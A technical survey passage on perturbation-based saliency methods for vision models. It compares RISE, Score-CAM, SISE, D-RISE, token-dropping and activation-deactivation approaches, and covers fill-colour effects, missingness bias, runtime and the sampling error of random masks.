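RISE's masks don't depend on the network, so they can hide or show any part of the picture, whether or not a channel responds to it. But many of the masks are uninformative. If a model recognises a dog only when four particular grid cells are all visible, then at $p = 0.5$, 15 runs in 16 return low scores and add little to the map. If the model recognises the dog from almost any fragment, nearly every run returns a high score, and only a few masks help separate the dog from the lawn.

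Score-CAM's masks follow shapes that the network responds to. But its map is a positively weighted sum of activation maps, so a region where all of them are low gets a low value even if hiding it would change the score. Such a region can affect the score because a cell in a late layer draws on a much wider area than its own 16 pixels. If a dog's collar raises the activation of a cell over the dog's face, Score-CAM highlights the face, whereas RISE can highlight the collar.

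RISE shows or hides each cell independently of the others, so its random masks also help prevent a cell from getting credit just for appearing alongside an important one. Regions in the activation maps that Score-CAM uses as masks don't vary independently. If the grass beside a dog is moderately active in every map that marks the dog, the grass gets some of the dog's credit, however many channels there are.

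RISE's masks are random, so its map changes from run to run. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, measured the variation in a method that uses RISE's masks to explain the distance between two inputs in a model's output space. For one pair of photographs, the average standard deviation per pixel between random seeds was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000. These figures fit the usual rule for random averages, that halving the error takes four times as many samples.

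Score-CAM always produces the same map for a given network, image and layer. An analyst can detect noise in RISE by running it twice, but can't find Score-CAM's errors that way. The closest equivalent is to run Score-CAM on another layer, which changes both the masks and the activation maps it sums.

### SISE: masks from several layers

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, object to RISE's instability and to the coarse maps that come from using only the last layer. Their method, SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation), takes masks from several layers and scores them much as RISE does:

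1. Run the model on the whole image and keep the activation maps from the last layer of each convolutional block. Blocks are the groups of layers between pooling layers, which shrink the maps, and VGG16 has five.
2. Compute gradients and discard every channel whose average gradient is zero or negative.
3. Enlarge the remaining maps, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, mask the image with each and record the target score.
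4. Make one map per layer by averaging that layer's masks, weighted by their scores, after dividing each mask by the sum of its own values.
5. Merge these maps from the earliest layer to the last. At each step, add the next layer's map, then blank out every place where that next map is weak.

In symbols, the map for one layer is

$$V(u) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[f(x \odot m)\,\frac{m(u)}{\sum_v m(v)}\right]$$

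where the average runs over the layer's remaining masks. SISE therefore takes its masks from activations, as Score-CAM does, but sums the masks themselves, as RISE does. The early layers have smaller cells, so they can add detail that Score-CAM's single layer lacks. To justify taking only the end of each block, Sattarzadeh and colleagues cite an experiment on residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. Removing one layer at a time did serious damage only at the pooling layers.

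The last merging step blanks out everything outside the strong areas of the final layer's map, so the early layers can sharpen an object's outline but cannot restore an object that the final layer's map misses. SISE's gradient filter can also discard both of two channels that carry duplicate evidence, because both gradients can be zero. This happens before any masked run has tested the channels.

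Dividing each mask by its size keeps large masks from giving the background high scores, and Sattarzadeh and colleagues want the resulting emphasis on small features for pictures with several objects. But the division can overcorrect, ranking a small region with a very low model score above a large region with a high one. For example, a mask that shows 100 pixels and scores 0.02 adds 0.0002 to each of them before averaging, while a mask that shows 10,000 pixels and scores 0.9 adds only 0.00009.

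### Closed models

Neither Score-CAM nor SISE can explain a model that its owner offers only as an online service, because both need the model's activations. *UNBOX* (2026) describes visual recognition as increasingly reliant on such models. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, note that masking works on vendors' closed systems for analysing tissue slides. RISE could even use a service that returns a label without a probability, by setting the target score to 1 when the label matches the class and 0 otherwise, though each run would then provide less information.

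*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses RISE as a control because it works the same way on every architecture. If a method designed for one architecture beats RISE on that architecture, the paper attributes the advantage to the method's fit with the model. I don't think this follows. RISE might also lose because its grid is poorly suited to the defects or because 4,000 masks leave too much noise.

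### D-RISE: explaining an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so it has no single output to use as a target score. It first produces many proposals, each with a box, a probability for every class and, in some detectors, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all. Masking the image can move these boxes, remove them or create new ones. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, deal with this in D-RISE by measuring whether a masked image still produces something like the original detection:

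1. Write the detection to be explained as a vector $d_t$, containing the corners of its box, an objectness of 1, and a probability of 1 for its class and 0 for every other class.
2. Mask the image with RISE's random masks and run the detector on each copy.
3. Compare every proposal $d_j$ from a masked copy with $d_t$, and take the highest similarity as that mask's weight.
4. Sum the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

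The similarity has three factors, for location, class and objectness:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the total area they cover. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the proposal's objectness.

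Suppose the target is a dog, and a masked copy yields a proposal with an IoU of 0.8, an objectness of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "sheep". The cosine is 0.6 divided by $\sqrt{0.46}$, or about 0.88, so the similarity is about 0.64. If a mask hides this dog but leaves another one visible beside it, the second dog's proposal matches the class but not the box, and its low IoU keeps the weight low because the factors are multiplied.

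The cosine depends only on the proportions between the class probabilities. In a detector whose class probabilities need not add up to 1, a mask could reduce them all to a tenth of their original values without changing the cosine. The loss of confidence would then show only in the objectness score, if the detector provides one.

Grad-CAM has difficulty separating neighbouring objects. Petsiuk and colleagues found that in YOLOv3, a widely used detector, it in effect displays a single activation map shared by several detections, so it highlights every object of a similar kind. Grad-CAM also needs an existing output from which to compute gradients, whereas D-RISE accepts any box and label, including those of an object the detector missed. In one photograph with a missed backpack, D-RISE's map marked the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the detector had recognised useful features and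 probably lost the object at a later stage, such as the step that deletes overlapping boxes. This explanation is worth investigating, but the weights for a missed object may all be small, and rescaling the map's colours could then make noise look like a highlight on the straps.

They also trained YOLOv3 on photographs in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. At test time, a dot placed elsewhere could make the detector report a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. The researchers already knew the detector had learned to use the dot, but the cause of an ordinary error is harder to identify from a map. In one photograph the detector mistook a television for a microwave. The paper's text attributes the error to the surroundings, while the caption to the same maps attributes it to the television's panel.

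*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews D-RISE and other methods for explaining detectors, such as BODEM and D-CLOSE, but says research on explaining detectors is scarce compared with work on classifiers.

### Why vision transformers supply weaker masks

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. In the common ViT-B/16, a 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. The network's layers mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the final classifier usually uses only that token.

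RISE needs no changes for a ViT because it masks the pixels. For methods based on activation maps, *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a ViT has no single equivalent of a convolutional activation map. Candidates include the patch tokens, the attention matrices and the outputs of several other stages. The closest match comes from the patch tokens, each of which is a list of 768 numbers. Taking the number at the same position in every token and arranging these values in a 14 by 14 grid gives one map, so each layer has 768 maps.

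Score-CAM usually takes its activation maps from the final layer, which is an odd choice for most ViT classifiers. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) explains that training never shapes the last layer's patch tokens in these models because the classifier doesn't use them, so its own analysis uses the layer before. DINOv2 is an exception because its classifier also uses the average of the patch tokens.

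*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) usually takes its masks from the transformer's last block. This is reasonable because a mask only has to outline a region, and running the model on the masked image measures that region's effect. The main difficulty is that the masks outline much the same regions. On the ImageNet validation set, pairs of masks from ViT-B/16 had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and clustering reduced the 768 masks to about 63 distinct ones. The 0.92 exaggerates the overlap because masks have no negative values. Even two unrelated masks with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of 0.75. But masks from ResNet50, a CNN, varied much more in the same comparison.

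The shape of a masked region can also reveal the object. In a photograph of a goldfish, one of the ViT's masks kept the background and blacked out the fish, leaving its silhouette. The probability of "goldfish" was still 0.973, so Score-CAM would give a high weight to a map of the background. When Xie and colleagues added random noise to the hidden pixels, the probability fell to 0.005. They suggest that ViTs may be particularly good at recognising shapes.

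*ViT-CX: Causal Explanation of Vision Transformers* reports that a vision transformer (ViT) can often recognise an object from any of several small patches, so nearly every mask scores close to 1. The weighted sum of the masks then mostly reflects how many masks leave each pixel visible. The paper's method, ViT-CX, clusters similar masks, adds noise and divides each pixel's total by that number. The paper also tests a version of Score-CAM that weights the masks by their raw scores before summing them. Wang and colleagues' original algorithm is different, so the failures in the paper's examples may not carry over exactly to it.

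### Dropping tokens instead of pixels

A transformer can process any number of tokens, so there is a way to hide a patch without putting anything in its place. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, remove the hidden patches' tokens altogether. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) works as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole image and keep the patch tokens from every layer. In a ViT with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, this gives 9,216 maps of 196 values.
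2. Group these maps into 1,024 clusters of similar maps and take the average of each cluster.
3. For each average, keep the 98 patches with the highest values.
4. Feed only those patches' tokens into the first transformer layer, and record the probability of the class.
5. Give each patch the average probability over the runs that included it, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

With $M_{ij} = 1$ if run $j$ keeps patch $i$, and $w_j$ for the probability in that run, the score of patch $i$ is

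$$\frac{\sum_j w_j M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

TIS scores each patch with RISE's average, but divides by the number of times the patch was actually visible. It gives each token its position in the image before dropping any, so the remaining tokens keep their places.

TIS doesn't select patches at random, so averaging doesn't protect against coincidence as it does in RISE. If the patches of grass nearest a dog always appear in the same clusters as the dog, they get the same score as the dog. TIS also isn't black-box, because it needs the model's activations and a way to feed in a shortened list of tokens. Englebert and colleagues add that it doesn't apply directly to hierarchical transformers such as Swin.

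They also report a bird that ImageNet labels "kite" but the model classified as "bald eagle" with a probability of 0.998. The map for "bald eagle" marked the bird, and the map for "kite" (probability 0.0004) marked the background. They interpret this as strong evidence that TIS distinguishes between classes. The softmax probably contributes as much to the result, because showing the bird raises the score for "bald eagle", which lowers the probability of "kite". When they removed the softmax, the map for "kite" could mark the bird, but the maps became less specific to each class.

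### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model that handles images and text, turns an image and a caption into two vectors that lie close together when their meanings match. It doesn't output a class probability, so Meijer and Bos use the cosine distance between the vectors as the target score. They apply RISE's masks to the image and leave the caption unchanged.

Meijer and Bos first tried to weight the masks by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001. These differences are lost in the noise that arises because some pixels are visible more often than others. Subtracting the average distance from every weight would remove that noise. They instead ranked the runs by distance, added up the masks from the 10% of runs at one end and subtracted those from the 10% at the other. Every selected mask counts equally, so the map doesn't show how much masking changed the caption's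 distance.

The share of the image left visible can change which features a map marks. Meijer and Bos found that, for a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", their maps marked the wheels when masks left 1% to 10% of the image visible, and the body of the car when masks left 20% to 90%. They suggest that wheels on their own may look like parts of a bicycle. Both maps could describe the model correctly, since they average over different sets of images.

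A model that writes an answer about a picture gives each word a probability, as does the captioning model that the RISE paper explained one word at a time. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) scores only the visually relevant words, because the probability of the whole answer also includes words that have nothing to do with the picture. Its method searches for a single best mask, whereas RISE averages over random ones, but RISE could use the same score.

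If the analyst fixes the answer in advance, RISE can get the probability of every word from one forward pass over each masked image and the full text. The number of passes therefore need not grow with the length of the answer, although *GLIMPSE* (2025) argues that it does for masking methods, making them impractical for long answers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, apply random masks to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and choose a robot's next movement. Their target score is the squared difference between the action $a_i$ chosen from masked image $i$ and the action $a^*$ chosen from the whole image. A large difference means that something important was missing, so they credit the hidden places instead of the visible ones:

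$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|a_i - a^*\|^2\,\big(1 - M_i(u)\big)$$

A high value shows that hiding a place changed the movement, but not whether the new movement was worse.

Zhang and colleagues then take the highest-scoring parts of the image, enough to make up a chosen percentage of the map's total, and measure what share of them lies in the irrelevant background. They report that this share predicts how well a robot's model copes with new surroundings, and say that it should be close to zero for a good model. But under this formula, as in RISE, an irrelevant place scores the average over all masks rather than zero, so if the chosen percentage is large enough, the selection will include background even for a model that ignores it.

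## What the model sees where pixels are hidden

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a mask must replace the content it hides with other values. RISE and Score-CAM therefore measure how the target score responds to the replacement, and their maps depend partly on the values chosen.

### Zero can mean black or grey

Most classifiers take normalised images. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues scale each colour channel to run from 0 to 1, then subtract a fixed average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divide by a fixed standard deviation. A pixel set to zero before this step is black, while one set to zero after it is the average colour, a warm mid-grey.

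With $\mu$ for the average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, multiplying by the mask after normalisation gives

$$m\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\big(mx + (1-m)\mu\big) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand side is what the model would receive if the hidden parts of the original picture had faded to $\mu$. If the multiplication comes before normalisation, they fade to black instead, so moving one line of code changes the baseline. A half-hidden white pixel has a red value of 0.74 if it fades to $\mu$ and 0.5 if it fades to black.

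Descriptions of RISE differ on what colour replaces hidden pixels. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* defines a hidden pixel as black, but RISE usually applies its masks after normalisation, which makes hidden pixels roughly grey. The fill colour would matter for the black sheep that a network apparently took for a cow. Black fill would remove the sheep's outline and the texture of its wool but keep its colour, so the map would show little effect from the colour. Grey fill would remove the colour as well.

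### Removal, output and summary

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how the method removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

They also set a condition for full removal. Let $F(x, S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. If two images $x$ and $x'$ are identical on $S$, then $F(x, S)$ must equal $F(x', S)$, so the hidden content can have no effect. RISE would meet this condition with strictly on/off masks, but in practice it does not quite do so, because enlarging the grid leaves many pixels partly visible. Score-CAM's masks are graded almost everywhere, so they dim most of the picture without removing it.

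The table gives the framework's entries for four methods and adds Score-CAM, which is not among the 26.

| Method | Removal | Output observed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean when the feature is included |
| LIME for images | Default values | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Values drawn from other inputs | Prediction | Shapley value |
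| Score-CAM | Graded masks over a baseline | Logit or probability | Activation maps weighted by scores |

Score-CAM fits the first two columns but not the third, because a summary in the framework uses only the model's outputs for different sets of visible features. Score-CAM also uses the activation maps, so two networks that gave identical scores for every masked image could still get different saliency maps.

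RISE and LIME may produce different maps of the same photograph because they summarise the model's scores differently, or just because LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. Only a comparison that uses the same fill in both methods would show the effect of the summary.

### What each fill leaves and adds

Filling the hidden pixels with a constant colour removes their content completely, but it can also add new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background. A classifier may label it "balloon" with high probability because of its outline, whatever the piece shows.

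Blurring avoids sharp outlines, and Petsiuk and colleagues consider false evidence a less severe problem with a blurred background. But they found that blurring small regions barely lowered the score. They explain that a good classifier can usually fill in the missing details from the surroundings and from the coarse light and dark areas that remain. A small but important feature could therefore look unimportant. Blurring also fails on large, smooth objects. *Explaining by Removing* gives the example of mountains, which still look like mountains when blurred.

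Random noise removes the colour and the coarse shading, but it adds a texture that few photographs contain. In an example from Xie and colleagues, noise stopped a ViT from recognising a goldfish's silhouette. The noise may have broken up the outline, or it may have lowered the score without affecting the outline.

A generative model can instead paint plausible content into the gap. FIDO-CA, one of the methods in the framework, draws the hidden part from a model of what usually accompanies the visible part. Averaged over many such fills, the output approaches

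$$F(x, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

One way to remove pixels is to average the classifier's output over all images that match the visible part. *Explaining by Removing* argues that only this kind of removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, though the average is difficult to compute.

Realistic fill can also restore the evidence a mask was meant to remove. If a mask hides a dog's muzzle and leaves the ears, the generator will probably paint another muzzle, and the score will hardly fall. Conversely, if a visible lawn leads the generator to paint dogs, the score for "dog" rises and the map marks the lawn as important, even if the classifier ignores grass. The map then reflects both what the classifier uses and what the generator has learned about which things occur together.

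### Strange images and missing features

The main objection to masking is that the masked copies are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on. The score may then drop because the image is unusual rather than because a feature is hidden.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this by blacking out patches 16 pixels wide in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 network often changed its prediction even when they removed the least relevant patches first. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, and these labels fit the grid of black squares better than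 the worm.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They report similar conclusions for other fills, patch sizes and architectures. They varied their training images only by random cropping and mirroring, so a network trained on images with cut-out or pasted patches might react less. RISE also hides half the image by default, but its cells are larger and have soft edges, which should make the masked image look less like a crossword. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), random removal may confuse a model more than orderly removal because the scattered holes add a pattern, which is a further risk for RISE.

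The bias harms some maps more than others. Suppose that in the four-cell example, each hidden cell lowers the score by a further 0.05 because it makes the picture look odd. The visible-minus-hidden value of every cell then rises by 0.05. The ranking stays the same, but the irrelevant lawn now looks like weak evidence for "dog". The ranking can change if some holes look odder than others. Grey fill barely shows on a grey road but stands out against a bright sky, so the sky could outrank the road even if both are irrelevant to the class. In Score-CAM, a channel may similarly get a low weight because its mask makes the picture look odd.

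The colour used to fill hidden pixels can change a LIME map. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random selections of patches would. RISE has much in common with LIME, so its maps may also depend on the fill, but this result doesn't show by how much.

One answer to the objection is that a masking map still correctly describes how the model responds to masked images. The flatworm's score does fall when the patch is covered, but the fall is questionable evidence that the patch mattered in the original photograph.

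### Making the removal less strange

RISE's soft masks are only a partial reply, since large grey patches remain.

Another solution is to train the model on masked images, so it learns to treat the fill as missing information. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions changed much less often as patches were removed. But the maps then explain the retrained network, not the original, as with CAM. Training also took about 20 hours on four GPUs, and a user who has access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot retrain it.

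Some methods keep the original model unchanged and train a second one to reproduce its outputs from partial inputs. The explanation then describes the original only as well as the second model imitates it.

With vision transformers, a simpler option is to drop the hidden tokens, as TIS does. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When the prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so LIME maps made this way cannot vary with it. This makes the maps consistent, but not necessarily accurate.

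### Activation-Deactivation

CNNs cannot drop part of an image in the same way. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, propose switching off the activations that correspond to the hidden area instead of changing its pixels. Their version for CNNs, ConvAD, needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Give the network the whole image, together with a mask that marks each pixel as visible or hidden.
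2. Run a convolution, in which each output position reads a small window of the input.
3. Calculate what fraction of each window is visible. If the fraction is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, mark the output position as hidden.
4. Set the activations at hidden positions to zero before the next convolution.
5. Carry the updated mask forward and repeat, with extra checks wherever the network changes the size of its activation maps.

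Chanchal and colleagues prove that the modified network gives exactly the original outputs when nothing is hidden. LayerMask, an earlier method with a similar aim, does not have this guarantee.

ConvAD needs no fill colour, but it still replaces content with zeros inside the network. This is probably less disruptive than a fill colour, because a zero after a ReLU means that a channel's pattern is absent, and later layers receive many such zeros from ordinary photographs.

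Some information also leaks, because a window on the border covers both visible and hidden pixels and the method cannot separate them. The experiments set $\tau$ to 0, so by the definition above, a position counts as hidden only when its entire window is hidden. This makes the hidden area shrink at every layer. In VGG16, a hidden square 32 pixels wide, the size of a RISE cell, would disappear from the mask during the third of the five blocks. Leakage is worst when a mask scatters many small holes across the image.

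Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three CNNs and three datasets, with 150 images from each dataset. For each image, they looked for a minimal set of pixels that was enough for the model to keep its classification. They then pasted these pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the model kept the same class, which they call robustness. They report that ConvAD's average robustness was 30 to 40% better than other methods'. No constant fill was consistently best across models and datasets.

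The size of the explanations makes this result harder to interpret, because a larger piece of the picture should survive pasting more often. The table gives the average share of the image in each explanation for ImageNet. The explanations come from the tool ReX and had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence.

| Model | Filled with zeros | Largest for any constant fill | ConvAD |
|---|---|---|---|
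| ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| RegNetY | 6.3% | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 26.7% |

ConvAD's robustness advantage was largest on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, but its explanations on those networks were also about one and a half times as large as the largest from any constant fill, so size may account for part of the advantage. When the class had to stay the same on photographs of other objects, with the same 90% requirement, ConvAD succeeded only about 20% of the time.

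The table also shows that changing only the constant fill can double how much of the image an explanation needs on ResNet-50. Even so, explanations from different constant fills overlapped more with one another than with ConvAD's. Their Dice scores, where 1 means complete overlap, were 0.56 to 0.78 with one another and at most 0.47 with ConvAD's. A RISE user can repeat a map with several colours and distrust whatever changes, but a region that stays the same could still come from an error that all the colours share.

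Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD with ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not with RISE or Score-CAM. Using it with RISE would require access to the network's internals, which RISE doesn't otherwise need. Score-CAM already needs access to the network's activations, but its graded masks would have to be converted to on/off masks.

### Colour-wise RISE

Colour-wise RISE, or MC-RISE, makes the effect of the replacement colour part of the explanation. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* describes the method, which hides each cell with probability 0.5 and fills it with red, green, blue, white or black at random. It then makes a separate map for each colour $k$:

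$$S(u, k) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid u \text{ has colour } k] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid u \text{ is visible}]$$

A negative value means that painting the region that colour lowers the score. If the value is negative for all five colours, the model probably relies on the texture or shape there. If only some colours lower the score, the original colour probably matters. A positive value for one colour suggests that the model would score the class higher if the region were that colour.

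The maps for road signs often differed between colours, while many of those for ImageNet photographs looked much the same for all five. This similarity need not conflict with the unstable LIME maps, because the two tests vary different things. Colour-wise RISE mixes all five colours in every masked image and compares their effects at one place, whereas Jain and colleagues changed the colour of all the hidden patches together. Making a separate map for each colour also takes more runs, because with 8,000 masks each cell is visible about 4,000 times but has any particular colour only about 800 times.

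In one case, a network misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". The map for "priority road" had a strongly positive value for red at the centre of the sign, where the photograph was nearly white. The paper suggests that the error came from a lack of red in the photograph, possibly because of overexposure. But the dataset is German, and German priority road signs have a yellow centre. Yellow was not among the five colours, and red was the closest to it, so the network may have been responding to red as a substitute.

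## How many forward passes the maps cost

A RISE map already takes many forward passes, and repeating it with several fill colours multiplies that number. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while a masking method runs the model again for every mask. The table gives the number of masked runs for one image 224 pixels wide.

| Method and settings | Masked runs | What sets the number |
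|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, patch 64 pixels wide, step of 8 | 441 | Patch width and step |
| Score-CAM on VGG16 | 512 | Channels in the last convolutional layer |
| Score-CAM on ResNet50 | 2,048 | Channels in the last convolutional layer |
| RISE on VGG16 | 4,000 | The user's choice |
| RISE on ResNet50 | 8,000 | The user's choice |

Occlusion and Score-CAM also need one forward pass on the whole image. Halving occlusion's step to 4 pixels raises its count to 1,681. Score-CAM needs four times as many masked passes on ResNet50 as on VGG16 because ResNet50's last convolutional layer has four times as many channels, even though its activation maps are coarser, 7 by 7 cells instead of 14 by 14.

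Score-CAM's masks, like RISE's, don't depend on the class, so explaining a second class needs no further runs. Explaining the effect of a second input variable may need more runs. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applies RISE to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and masks one input variable at a time, so explaining the effects of temperature, humidity and geopotential with 1,024 masks each would take 3,072 runs. It doesn't offer RISE for forecasts made in several steps, because each masked copy would need a series of runs.

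### From passes to seconds

The masked copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run many of them together as a batch. RISE's 8,000 masks take 80 batches of 100. Larger batches usually save time until they fill the processor or its memory. At 4 bytes per value, the 8,000 masks themselves occupy 1.6 gigabytes. RISE can reuse one set for every photograph, whereas Score-CAM has to make new masks each time.

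Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021) timed several methods on one Nvidia 2080Ti GPU and averaged the times across 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the methods was Group-CAM, a faster method related to Score-CAM, which they introduced in the same paper, *Group-CAM*. The last column gives their averages scaled up to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

| Method | Seconds per image | Time for 50,000 images |
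|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 25 minutes |
| Group-CAM | 0.09 | 75 minutes |
| Score-CAM | 2.46 | 34 hours |
| RISE | 38.23 | 22 days |

RISE took nearly 16 times as long as Score-CAM, but with the usual settings on ResNet50 it makes only about four times as many forward passes on masked inputs. If those settings were used, each pass took about 4.8 milliseconds in RISE and 1.2 in Score-CAM, so the number of passes can't explain the whole difference. Batch size and the time spent making masks could account for the rest, so another implementation might give a very different ratio.

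Hardware can also change which model is quickest to explain. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, tested six compact networks that detect whether a driver's eyes are open. The fastest network on a laptop GPU came fifth on the Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded systems. On the Jetson, the fastest network processed a pair of images within 12.7 milliseconds in 95% of runs, and the slowest within 64.1 milliseconds. At those speeds, the 4,096 masked copies the study used for each RISE map would take about 26 seconds on the fastest network and 131 seconds on the slowest.

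### The sampling error of RISE

The number of masks RISE needs depends on how much its scores vary. With $F_i$ for the target score in run $i$, the estimate for pixel $u$ is the average of $N$ independent values, $F_i M_i(u)/p$. The variance of such an average is the variance of one value divided by $N$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat S(u)\big) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(F\,M(u)\big)}{p^2 N}$$

The standard error is the square root of this, which is why halving it takes four times as many masks.

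Cell D in the four-cell example, the irrelevant lawn, shows how large the error can be. The target score is 0.9 in three eighths of the masks and 0.1 in the rest, so the average of its square is

$$\mathbb{E}[F^2] = 0.375 \times 0.81 + 0.625 \times 0.01 = 0.31$$

D is visible half the time, regardless of the score. The average of $F\,M(D)$ is therefore $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and its variance is

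$$\mathrm{Var}\big(F\,M(D)\big) = 0.5 \times 0.31 - 0.2^2 = 0.115$$

With 100 masks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.115/(0.25 \times 100)}$, or about 0.07. With 4,000, it is about 0.01. The exact gap between the ear in cell B and the lawn in cell D is 0.1, so the lawn would outrank the ear in roughly one sample in ten with 100 masks, and almost never with 4,000. If the gap were only 0.01, as it might be for a minor feature in a photograph, even 4,000 masks would not be enough to rank the two cells reliably.

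Much of the error is the noise that arises because chance leaves some pixels visible more often than others. For a model that returned the same score $c$ for every masked copy, this alone would give each pixel a standard error of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this noise is $c/\sqrt{N}$. Subtracting the average score from each run's score removes it. In the four-cell example, the subtraction reduces the variance of the gap between B and D from $0.61/N$ to $0.29/N$, so about half as many masks give the same precision.

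The saving in forward passes is far greater for a model whose output has a large constant part. In one case Koprolin and colleagues tested, the target was the air temperature about 5.5 kilometres above the North Atlantic, around 250 kelvin. Replacing the input with a smoothed baseline changed the forecast by only about 0.5 kelvin. Under the original RISE formula with 1,024 masks, the constant part alone would give each place a standard error of about 8 kelvin, hiding any real effect. Koprolin and colleagues therefore subtract the averages of the scores and the mask values, and divide by the variation in the mask values.

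### How far repeated runs agree

The formula predicts the error for a known model. For a real model, researchers usually test the map by making it again with new masks. Brunke and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 network, a 7 by 7 grid and $p = 0.5$, and got matching maps for only 389 of 1,000 photographs. They used three sets of 32,768 masks per photograph, which took about 98 million forward passes.

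They measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of maps and counted a photograph as converged if every distance was below a threshold. They set the threshold at the most common distance among 1,000 photographs and checked by eye that it gave sensible results. Many photographs will inevitably be above such a threshold, so the figure of 389 depends partly on this choice. The test is better evidence that photographs differ greatly in how many masks they need. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the three maps were nearly indistinguishable at 32,768 masks, but at the usual 8,000 some pairs were still above the threshold.

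Brunke and colleagues suggest why the maps of the goldfish photograph agreed at $p = 0.1$ but not at $p = 0.5$. When half the image is visible, at least one goldfish usually is too, so almost every run scores high. The true map then has little contrast, and the high average score keeps the noise large. Even at $p = 0.1$, the maps converged only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

Repeatable maps can still differ from one choice of settings to another. For the goldfish, the researchers tried 20 combinations of grid size and $p$, and the combinations that converged gave visibly different maps. Using more masks reduces the random error for a given combination but doesn't help in choosing one.

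Koprolin and colleagues ran a similar check on Aurora with a grid of 18 by 36 cells, using between 32 and 1,024 masks. The average correlation between maps from two independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 to 0.68. These figures fit the formula closely. Suppose each map is the true map plus independent noise, with the noise variance proportional to $1/N$. Then the correlation between two such maps is

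$$r = \frac{V}{V + E/N}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true map from place to place and $E/N$ is the variance of the noise. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies 0.06 at 32 masks, as they found. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,200 masks.

They also report a "self-correlation" that rose from about 0.30 at 32 masks to 1.00 at 1,024. It probably compares each partial map with the finished map from the same run, because the formula then gives 0.30 at 32 masks. If so, the final 1.00 doesn't show that the map converged, because that value compares the finished map with itself and would be 1.00 however noisy the map was. Agreement between maps from independent sets of masks is the better test of convergence.

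Florez-Zela compared RISE maps for 64 eye images, made from three independent sets of 2,048 masks with an 8 by 8 grid. He describes their agreement as moderate and gives this as one reason not to use RISE results to decide whether a model is fit for use. The main maps in his study used twice as many masks, so they should be somewhat more stable.

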